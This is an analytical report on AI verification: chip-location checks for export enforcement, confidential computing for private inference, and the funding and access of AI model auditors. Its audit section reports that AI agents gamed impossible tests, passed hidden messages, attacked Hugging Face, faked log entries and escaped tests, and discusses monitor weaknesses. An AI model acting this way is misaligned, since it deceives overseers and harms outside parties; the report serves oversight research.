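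Foster was promoting his own bill, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but his story is plausible because Nvidia had been offering software with a location feature for months. The two statements may also be compatible. It is easy to make an honest customer's chip report its location, and the association may have meant that nobody had shown how to do this against a determined smuggler. The association did not make that distinction, which suited an industry that opposed the bill.

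Nvidia changed its policy in November 2026, during a scandal. News outlets reported that Huang had had an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the US was investigating for smuggling chips to China. American officials reportedly suspected her of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang resigned and returned as chief executive 11 days later. On 30 November, the day before House lawmakers were due to question him, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the US that rent out its chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence to show the chips' identity and location in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. Nvidia said the requirement would help combat smuggling, and also supported legislation to put the remote-access rules on a firmer legal basis.

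Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Bloomberg's reporters described this as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. On 3 December, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang about smuggling and the sales to Megaspeed (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang had changed his account and now conceded that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that the company had followed the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), described Fleet Intelligence as technology "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", although a year earlier the company had declined to say whether it could do that.

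This comes close to comparing one builder before and after its circumstances changed. The evidence suggests that political pressure changed who had to use the software and what Nvidia said it was for, but there is much less evidence that it changed the engineering. Nvidia had built the location feature into a product for customers who wanted to look after expensive equipment, and it could make the optional feature a condition of sale within weeks of the scandal. But the product had appeared seven months after lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, so Nvidia may have included the location feature partly in the hope of avoiding a law.

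In November 2026, Nvidia said Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips, about 2.5% of the four million in Baker and colleagues' 2025 estimate of replacement costs. The new requirement will raise that share, but it doesn't cover buyers who never intended to run a cloud service and send the chips straight to China. To catch them, Nvidia or the government would need a complete list of sales and someone to visit the addresses where chips don't respond. Nvidia said it would continue to visit customers' sites after delivery. Huang told the senators that no company could stop smuggling alone.

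### Whether an agreement between states could use it

In AI verification terms, the prover here is a cloud company that claims its chips are where the licence says they are, and the verifier is an American agency. Nvidia supplies the evidence and also earns money from the sale. The agency may accept this arrangement because Nvidia is subject to American law and has much to lose. A foreign government has less reason to trust Nvidia.

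Location checks would have some use in an international agreement on AI. Regular replies from every chip would help inspectors keep an accurate register of chips, which both Shavit's scheme and early flexHEGs would need. The replies would also make it harder to hide an undeclared data centre.

A location check can't show whether a chip is training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. Fleet Intelligence also monitors chips' health and performance, which could give some idea of how busy they are. But a busy chip might be doing permitted work, and the operator could falsify the readings. A verifier would still need something like network taps, power probes or attested records of each job.

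The dependence on Nvidia is a more basic obstacle. If the American government could obtain copies of the secret keys in Nvidia's chips, it could answer challenges on behalf of chips that were somewhere else. A Chinese verifier could not rule this out by measuring delays, because the delay shows only how far away the key is. Publishing the software's code wouldn't help either, since the keys are in the hardware. The system also can't show an American verifier where Chinese-made chips are, because those chips don't have Nvidia's keys.

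Nvidia's requirement is also one-sided. Cloud companies outside the US have to show where their chips are, and the reports are for American audits. A treaty would have to give each side comparable information about the other. In principle, each government could run its own landmark servers, since the limit on signal speed is the same for everybody. They would still have to agree on keys that neither side could secretly copy, and on how to treat chips without suitable security features.

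A chip's protection is good enough for export enforcement if opening the chip and extracting its key costs more than a smuggler can earn from selling the chip. But a government that wanted a decisive lead in AI might willingly pay that much. This may be why Longview, which had less capable cheaters in mind than the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was keener on location checks.

### What a mandate speeds up

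Supporters of the Chip Security Act argue that location checks would allow more trade. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that without the checks, the Commerce Department must either restrict exports broadly, which sends buyers to Chinese suppliers, or approve more exports and accept smuggling. The Fund argues that checks would let the department approve sales to honest customers. CNAS proposed a similar bargain in 2024.

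There is some evidence that customers would accept the software. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that his company would adopt the software if promising to do so helped customers get approval. He also complained that the new export rules were adding compliance work for honest customers and might vilify a whole region. His company wants the software because it might help to get a licence. There was no such demand for the snapshots in Shavit's scheme, so even an indirect legal incentive can create a buyer.

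The case that a mandate speeds up development is weaker than the case that it speeds up use. Nvidia began requiring Fleet Intelligence before Congress had passed anything, but it was under pressure from a scandal, an expected law and a new licensing rule, and nobody can separate their effects. Together they quickly led to wider use of a free program that already existed. The harder work, such as protecting keys from a state or locating a chip to within 100 km of a border, would take money and time, and a company can satisfy a legal requirement without doing it. If the Commerce Department accepts audits and certificates, as the 2025 draft would allow, exporters may choose whichever is cheapest. The later phases of the Senate bill could change this by requiring stronger protections, but that would also give more weight to the objections about security and foreign trust.

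An American law requiring location tracking would make neutral verification harder, though the effect is hard to measure. China's regulator objected to location tracking when it was only an American proposal meant to deny chips to China. A law would give the regulator a better reason for suspicion and could make Chinese officials wary of other features that rely on the same keys, including attestation for a treaty that China might otherwise want to join. But export controls, smuggling and Chinese efforts to replace Nvidia's chips all existed before the bill, and dropping it would not make Nvidia a neutral supplier. The mandate would add to distrust that a treaty would have to deal with anyway, most likely through equipment that both sides can build and inspect.

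## What customers pay for: proof of private and correct AI service, 2023 to 2026

Nvidia's location software was optional for customers until political pressure led the company to announce that cloud companies outside the US would have to use it. Confidential computing spread differently, because some customers wanted it for themselves. A hospital that sends patients' records to an AI service would want to know that nobody at the service can read them, and may also want to know that its answers come from the model it pays for. Both claims fall under AI verification because an outsider can check them, though here the outsider is a customer rather than a government.

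### From a sealed machine to a certificate

The service first creates a protected virtual machine, an isolated computer inside a larger server. The server's main processor, usually made by Intel or AMD, encrypts this machine's memory with a key that stays inside the processor. The company running the server can still switch the machine off, but it sees only encrypted data if it reads the memory. The processor also computes a hash of the software the machine loads.

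The protected machine then checks that the AI chip beside it is genuine and in confidential mode, using the chain of certificates that Gu and colleagues traced. The machine and the chip set up a shared key and encrypt all traffic between them. Inside the chip, the model works on unencrypted numbers because calculating with encrypted ones would be far too slow. The chip blocks access from outside.

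Before sending the prompt, the customer's program sends the machine a random number. The processor signs a report containing this number, the hash of the software and a public key. As in the location check, the random number shows that the report is new. The customer's program checks that the signature leads back to the chipmaker, and compares the hash with those the customer accepts. Phala's *Private Inference*, a seller's account of its own service, describes making this comparison on the customer's computer, so the customer doesn't have to take Phala's word for the result. The program then encrypts the prompt with the public key, so that only the protected machine can read it. The software in that machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

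A hash is useful only to someone who knows what the software does. Ideally the provider publishes its source code, so that outsiders can build the program themselves and check that they get the same hash. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes public logs that also keep old certificates and code changes, so that an auditor can find out later what ran on a given day. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for such services, objects that Google publishes neither the source code nor the finished program for its service. Without either, a certificate can show that the program hasn't changed, but the customer still has to trust whoever wrote it.

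### What it costs and who uses it

The protection slows a language model's responses only slightly. Zhu, Yin and colleagues, some of them at Phala, measured the slowdown on Nvidia's Hopper chips in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024). It was below 7% for most typical requests and almost zero for larger models and longer texts. The chip calculates at nearly its usual speed, and most of the delay comes from encrypting data on its way in and out. A provider that lost 7% of its capacity would need about 108 chips to do the work of 100. Phala has a commercial reason to publish a low figure, but the explanation is plausible because a model does a great deal of calculation for every word it sends. The figure is a poor guide to the slowdown in training, when chips exchange far more data.

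Apple, Google and Meta all run services of this kind, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*. In *Private AI*, TikTok engineers Sun and Guzzo (2026) presented a similar design meant to hide users' prompts from TikTok's own employees and infrastructure suppliers. These companies can justify paying for the protection without selling it separately if it persuades people to share more data with a model.

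Among start-ups, Phala, NEAR AI and Venice sell private access to AI models, while OPAQUE sells software that lets businesses use AI on confidential data. OPAQUE (2026) announced in February that it had raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million. Its investors included the investment arm of Intel, which makes processors with the necessary features.

Demand for protected hardware is still small among customers who compare providers. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers, handles about 25 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. Miller estimates that providers using protected hardware handle 0.5% of these or less, which is at most 125 billion tokens. This leaves out Apple's users and companies that buy directly from providers, but it suggests that most OpenRouter customers choose a provider for reasons other than protected hardware.

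### Two breaches in November 2026

The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Attackers had entered through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected machine, and the server they breached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. OpenRouter had been sending Phala between 40 and 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, but sent none after 11 November.

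NEAR AI had the protection on, but between 6 and 8 November an attacker ran malicious code through a flaw in the software inside it, an open-source program that NEAR AI used to serve models. A certificate could correctly identify this program without showing the customer that it had a flaw.

Outsiders could have found the problem, and Teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, nearly did. It had warned in August that the program's administrative functions required no password, but it missed the two other faults that the attacker combined. At Venice, four volunteer reviews, including one by Miller, failed to find a weakness that could have let an insider read customers' answers. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software these three companies rely on, and of no provider that pays bounties for finding flaws in it.

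Customers therefore pay for certificates, but hardly anybody pays for examining what has been certified. Providers do lose business after a breach, as Phala's lost traffic shows, but that risk is a weaker incentive to address flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gain

OpenAI has long offered some business customers "zero data retention", a promise not to keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing. The promise makes misuse harder to detect. For example, someone planning a cyberattack can split it into questions that each look like ordinary research (The Next Web, *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*). To notice the pattern, a safety system has to look at many requests together, so somebody has to store them.

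OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published in August, describes a way around this called Private Safety Processing. The customer keeps the records on its own systems, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems search the records for signs of misuse. OpenAI's staff learn the type and severity of any problem found, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because American law requires OpenAI to report them. The scheme covers business customers and software developers, but not consumer ChatGPT plans.

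OpenAI followed the announcement with a white paper, and on 29 September it presented a broader business package that includes Private Inference (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). Private Inference adds confidential computing, which keeps prompts sealed while the model processes them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of customers had begun testing it. The product was at an early stage and had no published price, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026).

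In 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published an outline of confidential inference. *OpenPcc* describes the paper as a high-level overview without a deployable system. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a scheme for businesses, called EFS, that resembles OpenAI's safety processing. Customers' data stays in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated alerts go straight to them without Anthropic's employees reading anything. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic doesn't charge for the scheme, though customers pay their cloud company for storage and traffic.

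Both companies can expect to earn money from the additional use of their models. OpenAI wrote that it had heard its customers "loud and clear" on the need for predictable protection, and that some of them handle health data, financial records and unpublished research. These customers may be unable to buy a model without such protection. Sealed machines can also protect the developer's weights from the cloud company that hosts them. They also keep the developer from being forced to hand over customer data, because it can't read that data. In its copyright case against OpenAI, the New York Times obtained an order for 20 million user chats, although a scheme limited to business customers would not have protected consumers' chats from that order.

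OpenAI also expects a benefit for safety. In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that encryption and attestation can support strong safeguards against misuse without giving a provider broad access to users' data. If the certified software included a misuse filter, a customer or regulator could in principle check that the filter was running. But they would need to know what the filter does, and a developer might refuse to publish details that would help people evade it. OpenAI could instead let an independent auditor inspect the code, but then the customer would have to trust the auditor.

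### Checking which model answers

A customer may get private service from the wrong model. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so other companies can run them and sell access. Some of these vendors save money by storing the weights less precisely, and others set the model up badly. Customers who get poor answers may blame Kimi rather than the vendor.

Moonshot therefore released a test, now called the Kimi Vendor Verifier. The original version sent every vendor the same requests, many of which should lead the model to use an outside tool such as a search engine. It then compared each vendor's results with those from Moonshot's own service, based on how often the model used a tool and whether it formatted the instruction correctly. Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, so low scores for them could bring it business. But Moonshot published the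 test, so a vendor that disputes a score can rerun it.

Language models vary their answers, so a small difference proves nothing. Suppose that an honest copy completes a fraction *p* of the tasks and that each service gets *n* requests. The typical chance difference between two honest services, the standard error, is

√(2*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 1,000, this is about 1.3 percentage points, and 95% of chance differences will be smaller than 2.6 points. The tester would usually detect a compressed model that scores five points lower. If the vendor used it for only half of the requests, the gap would shrink to 2.5 points, and the tester would need about four times as many requests to detect it as reliably. A vendor that recognised the test could also answer it with the full model and use the compressed one for everyone else.

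The comparison needs a copy that the tester trusts. Anyone with enough chips can run their own copy of Kimi, but customers can't do this with OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models, whose weights are secret. They can ask the same questions every week and notice when the answers change, but they can't tell whether the developer replaced the model, adjusted it or altered its instructions.

Attestation can help here if the certified hash covers the weights as well as the software. The developer could then show, without revealing the weights, that the model answering customers is the one it tested for dangerous abilities. A zero-knowledge proof is another option. It shows mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, and it requires no trust in a chipmaker. Cryptocurrency investors put $3 million into Giza, a start-up working on such proofs (Weiss, 2023). The proofs were slow, which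 gave confidential computing a large advantage with customers who wanted an answer in seconds. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, which is small by the standards of leading developers.

### Lucid Computing

Lucid Computing, a start-up incorporated in December 2024, sells attestation to customers who need to show where their data goes. For example, data-residency rules and contracts may require a company's records to stay in the European Union. A cloud company can promise this, but its invoice doesn't prove which machine did the work. Lucid combines confidential computing with the kind of timed location check described earlier.

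The result is a signed certificate that Lucid calls an AI Passport. It records the model, the machine and the results of any policy checks, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026). Lucid's *AI Passports* also lists a hash of the running software and an expiry date. Developers can use a simulated mode, but Lucid's *Confidential Computing & TEEs* warns customers never to use it for real work because it guarantees nothing. A passport issued in this mode records that no hardware attested to it, so a customer who reads that field could catch a mistake like Phala's.

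Nexithon reported that Lucid, with about 15 employees, closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November 2026. That total is less certain than the small part invested by Acheter-Louer.fr, a French property-media group. It bought shares for $249,992, which would give it 0.24% of the company. Dividing the price by that stake values Lucid at about $104 million. But the 0.24% assumes that investors take up the whole round, which seems inconsistent with the statement that the round had already closed.

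Lucid is a poor test of ordinary commercial demand because its investors include Halcyon Futures and the Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund, whose interest in AI safety probably makes them more patient than most. Its chief executive, Kristian Rönn, used to work on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, according to MATS's *Lucid Computing*. The company has its first commercial contracts, but its revenue so far comes from engineering services and renting out computing power. Nexithon's article doesn't show how much anybody has paid for the certificates alone.

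Lucid decided to rent out its own chips partly because its strongest guarantees require control of the whole path from the chip to the customer, which is difficult in somebody else's data centre. Renting also gives Lucid something to sell while demand for proof develops. The drawback is that Lucid then both runs the machines and checks the claims about them. It tries to reduce dependence on itself by publishing specifications and helping to develop Sovereignty Certificates, an open standard for proving which country a chip is in.

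### Whether a treaty could use these tools

The British government has already used a commercial tool of this kind in a small pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined. The tool could keep both the developer's secrets and the government's tests hidden, and both sides had reason to cooperate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) accepts that confidential computing can already support checks on less sensitive work at a limited scale.

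Rival states would have more trouble trusting a chipmaker's certificates than a hospital does. A hospital trusts Intel and Nvidia because neither has an obvious reason to help a cloud company read patients' records. A Chinese verifier would have the same doubts about an American chipmaker's certificates as about Nvidia's location checks, and an American verifier would doubt Chinese ones. Replacing the chipmaker's key with one from a neutral body would help only if both sides could also confirm that the chip had no backdoor.

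The prover would also own the building that houses the servers. In 2025 academic researchers with physical access to servers used inexpensive equipment to break the protections in Intel's and AMD's processors. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all regard such attacks as outside the scope of their security guarantees. A cloud company would risk its business by attacking its own customers this way, but a state hiding a forbidden training run would have unlimited time with the machines. Lucid treats what such an attacker can achieve as an open question and lists it among the research projects it offers to MATS fellows.

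Commercial certificates also cover only the work that someone chose to certify. The hospital cares only about its own prompts, but a verifier checking a limit on training cares most about the other chips in the building. Lucid's researchers acknowledge that their system can't find a cluster that nobody enrolled. Tools for listing a data centre's jobs have a similar limit. Nvidia's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) describes software that records which AI workloads run on a cluster, but the software recognises only certain types of job, and only in the parts of the cluster where the operator turned it on. That is enough for a manager who has lost track of the company's software, but it is of little use for catching a manager who wants to hide something.

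Confidential computing could make some checks harder. A cloud company that can't see inside its customers' machines knows less about what they are running, so its records would be less useful to an inspector. The customer would also have to let the inspector see the certificates, and a business buying privacy has no reason to do so unless a law or the cloud contract requires it.

The Oxford group concluded that industry was unlikely to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control. It called for serious investment in secure data centres and verification equipment, and thought that a system able to cover highly sensitive work might take a few years of intense effort to build. The obstacle is partly commercial, because stronger tamper protection would make every chip more expensive, but only a few buyers face an attacker who would open one.

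The reply is that a treaty would need not only a secure design but also people to manufacture the equipment in large numbers, repair it, correct its software when researchers find faults, and train others to use it. Customers pay for this work year after year, whereas a grant for a prototype usually ends when the prototype is finished. Nvidia already builds confidential computing into its main data-centre chips, and cloud companies have learned to run it. Its users also learned things from the breaches of November 2026 that a laboratory test might have missed, such as what happens when a busy company leaves a server in the wrong mode.

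This is a good argument for reusing the parts that don't depend on whom the verifier trusts: encrypted links, methods for building identical software from published code, public logs and standard certificate formats. It is weaker for the chipmaker's keys and the protection against physical attack, because more customers like the current ones would increase Nvidia's revenue without giving it a reason to change either. A government could give Nvidia a reason by ordering chips with stronger protection for its own secret work, and it would probably want the keys for itself.

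## Who pays the auditors of AI models, 2023 to 2026

A customer can use attestation to find out which model produced an answer, but not whether the developer tested that model well or what the developer left out of its published results. To learn that, an outsider has to examine the model and the developer's records, and often question its employees, and the developer controls access to all three.

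Early in 2023, OpenAI let a small team at a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, test early versions of GPT-4. The team looked for signs that the model could copy itself and acquire money or computers without human help. OpenAI did not let the team train the model further, though further training might have revealed hidden abilities, and the team never tested the version that OpenAI released. The team later became a separate nonprofit called METR.

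### Auditors who need an invitation

METR runs on donations. In 2024 it won about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which collects large gifts from philanthropists, but METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) still asked for funding for all its main work. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, though it accepts free credits for running their models. Its access has grown greatly since 2023. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge. Nobody could have reached this conclusion from public documents, and any of the four companies could have refused to take part.

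The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), the nonprofit that Brundage co-founded, opened in January 2026 with $7.5 million in donations towards a target of $13 million. Its donors included Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures (also an investor in Lucid) and some current and former employees of AI companies. AVERI drafts standards for audits and has proposed four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks strong enough for a treaty. It did not set out to audit anyone itself, so it has less to lose than METR if it annoys a developer, but it also learns less about what happens inside AI companies.

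The UK AI Security Institute has far more money. Some people also want it to build hardware checks. The British government founded it in 2023 with £100 million and later gave it about £66 million a year, but it has no legal right to see a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had not let the institute test models before release, five months after a summit at which they had promised to cooperate. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

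That counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. In May 2026 the centre announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Officials described these as renegotiated versions of Biden-era agreements, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Soon afterwards, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to show security agencies their models with the strongest hacking abilities up to 30 days before release. Developers can decline, and the government gained no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

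| Auditor | Money | What it can demand from a developer | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, plus free credits from developers | Nothing | Whether METR gets in, for how long, and which secrets it may publish |
| AVERI | Donations | Nothing | Whether to adopt its standards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Public money | Nothing under the terms on which it was founded | Which models it sees, and when |
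| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Public money | Nothing; it can't block a release | Whether to sign an agreement |

The British institute's budget is several times METR's, but it needs the same kind of invitation. In the EU, the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model without an invitation and appoint outside experts to evaluate it. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

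### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each exercise asks an AI agent to break into a program through one particular flaw. Perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one of these started looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the scoring worked.

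These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its 37-page account, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

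OpenAI paid METR no fee but gave it free credits for running OpenAI's models, and METR used about $400,000 worth. METR couldn't keep the credits as income, so they were a weaker inducement than a fee would have been. But they determined how much of the evidence METR's three people could review. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts (records of everything an agent did and reasoned), many of them millions of words long, and METR had to give most of the reading to AI agents. OpenAI at first limited these AI agents to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally to 400 million at METR's request. METR had no other way to examine so much material in six days, so the inquiry would have been slower or shallower if OpenAI had refused.

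GPT-5.6 Sol did the reading and had also supplied about 5% of the attacking agents. METR found that it made mistakes and was too charitable to the agents it was reading about. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR did not catch it lying but could not rule that out.

OpenAI also decided much of what METR could look at. It set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the unauthorised message boards that agents had been using in training since May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request. The questions did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. They also left out three subjects that METR had earlier proposed for such inquiries, which were how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part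 of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it.

Within these limits, OpenAI was generous. The visit was meant to last two days, and OpenAI picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out in its drafts what was missing, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped. Nine OpenAI researchers answered questions in some depth.

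METR then tested whether the new set was complete. It drew 100 random messages from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity. If missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have had only about a 0.6% chance of including none of theirs (0.95^100). The check is useful and takes little effort, but OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so it could not have exposed a developer that withheld parts of both. METR also found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. Auditors of an AI company's logs therefore have to consider forgery by the models as well as by the company.

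OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. It allowed 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private version contained more than 100. In response, METR stated on the first page that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI had not removed anything important without letting METR mention it. A statement like this lets an auditor that can't insist on publication tell readers what kind of information is missing, and it may be the most reusable product of the inquiry.

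Nobody paid METR for the audit, but it still had reason to be gentle because it wanted to be invited back. METR disclosed in a footnote that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and agreeing on redactions. METR stands by its conclusions on the seven questions.

Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. In comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that using the suspect model to read the evidence would fail completely if models were conspiring, and compared the inquiry to a cover-up. Another replied that OpenAI had let the team come back twice. The dropped questions seem more important than either point, though both are fair. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding'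 safety commitments* says the New York Times reported in September, from company emails, that OpenAI had ignored employees' warnings about security months before the attack. The public learned this from leaked documents. METR could not have reported it, because it had agreed not to assess the safeguards. OpenAI also faces a class action over the attack, and a court can order a company to hand over documents that it would never offer to an auditor.

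According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped from tests or faked results. It called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with permission to run the models and analyse their training data.

### A verdict based on withheld evidence

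Anthropic gives METR a different job, reviewing the company's own arguments that its models are safe. In March METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and other material, and METR also reviewed a revised version of the report. In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. The updated version of that review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, says that Anthropic had not adequately supported this conclusion.

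In August Anthropic published a new 186-page risk report. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post about the report, lists the three dangers the report covers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

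METR published its review of that argument on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic gave METR but withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

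Without the private access, a reviewer relying on the public report would have had a higher opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, because describing how a monitor fails could help people or future models evade it. But withholding them also made the published evidence more flattering than the full evidence, and only Anthropic and its chosen reviewer could tell.

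The review is also evidence that an unpaid auditor who relies on invitations need not be lenient. METR had criticised Anthropic in May, Anthropic invited it back, and METR criticised it again. But Anthropic is only one developer, and perhaps an unusually tolerant one. A company unwilling to accept such a review wouldn't ask for one, so the published reviews can't show how METR would treat a less willing company.

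Readers have to take METR's word for what the withheld examples showed. A second team with the same access could check METR's judgement without publishing anything secret, but nobody had arranged this. The finding will also go out of date quickly. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, someone has to reassess it each time the models improve, and Anthropic can decide each time whether to allow the reassessment.

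### What happened when polluters stopped paying their auditors

Nobody has run an experiment on how payment affects auditors of AI models. The best evidence comes from a trial involving factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat required certain plants with a high potential to pollute to have a private auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 such plants to new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest stayed under the existing ones. Under the new rules, each plant was assigned an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. A separate team of engineers repeated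 the measurements at some of the plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if the repeat measurements confirmed their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot) in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was breaking the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the difference came from their incentives, not their skill or character.

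Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. The plants presumably worried about truthful reports because the regulator that received them could close a plant down.

This experiment is much stronger evidence about incentives than anything in the history of AI verification, because the researchers assigned the rules by lottery. But they changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. Central payment alone might have done little if the plants had still chosen their auditors.

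The main lesson probably applies to any developer that hires its own auditor, as the companies in the White House accord have agreed to do. Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could all take the same measurements. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers and very few teams that can examine their models, so there would be few auditors to choose from. A developer would also have to show its secrets to whichever team was chosen, and that team might be working for a rival.

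AI audits would also be harder to recheck. A second engineer can measure the same chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. There is no such limit for the risk of misalignment, and two honest teams could read Anthropic's evidence and disagree. Rechecks might still work for factual questions, such as whether a developer ran the tests it claims to have run or whether a set of transcripts is complete.

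Unlike Gujarat's auditors, METR already works without the developer's money, so central payment would not remove the pressure it described in its footnote. That pressure comes from the developer's control over access. A reform like Gujarat's would need a law requiring developers to admit an auditor chosen by someone else. Gujarat's plants already had to undergo audits before the trial began, but American AI developers had no similar duty under any of the 2026 measures described here.

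### Licensing the verifiers

The most developed American proposal is to license private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check AI systems. It is a version of the "regulatory market" that Brundage and colleagues raised in 2020. The proposal's main promoter is Fathom, a nonprofit that also gave money to AVERI. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a plan in which the government decides which outcomes it wants, licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems achieve them, and developers volunteer for the checks in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty.

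Supporters argue that governments can't keep up with the technology and that nobody should trust companies to assess their own work. Specialist verifiers could change their tests as models change, without waiting for a new law. Under the scheme, funding for verification would also no longer depend on a few donors or on what a legislature is willing to spend. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from corporations, including AI developers. It counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among those moving towards independent verification. These companies may want outside checks, or they may prefer a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one.

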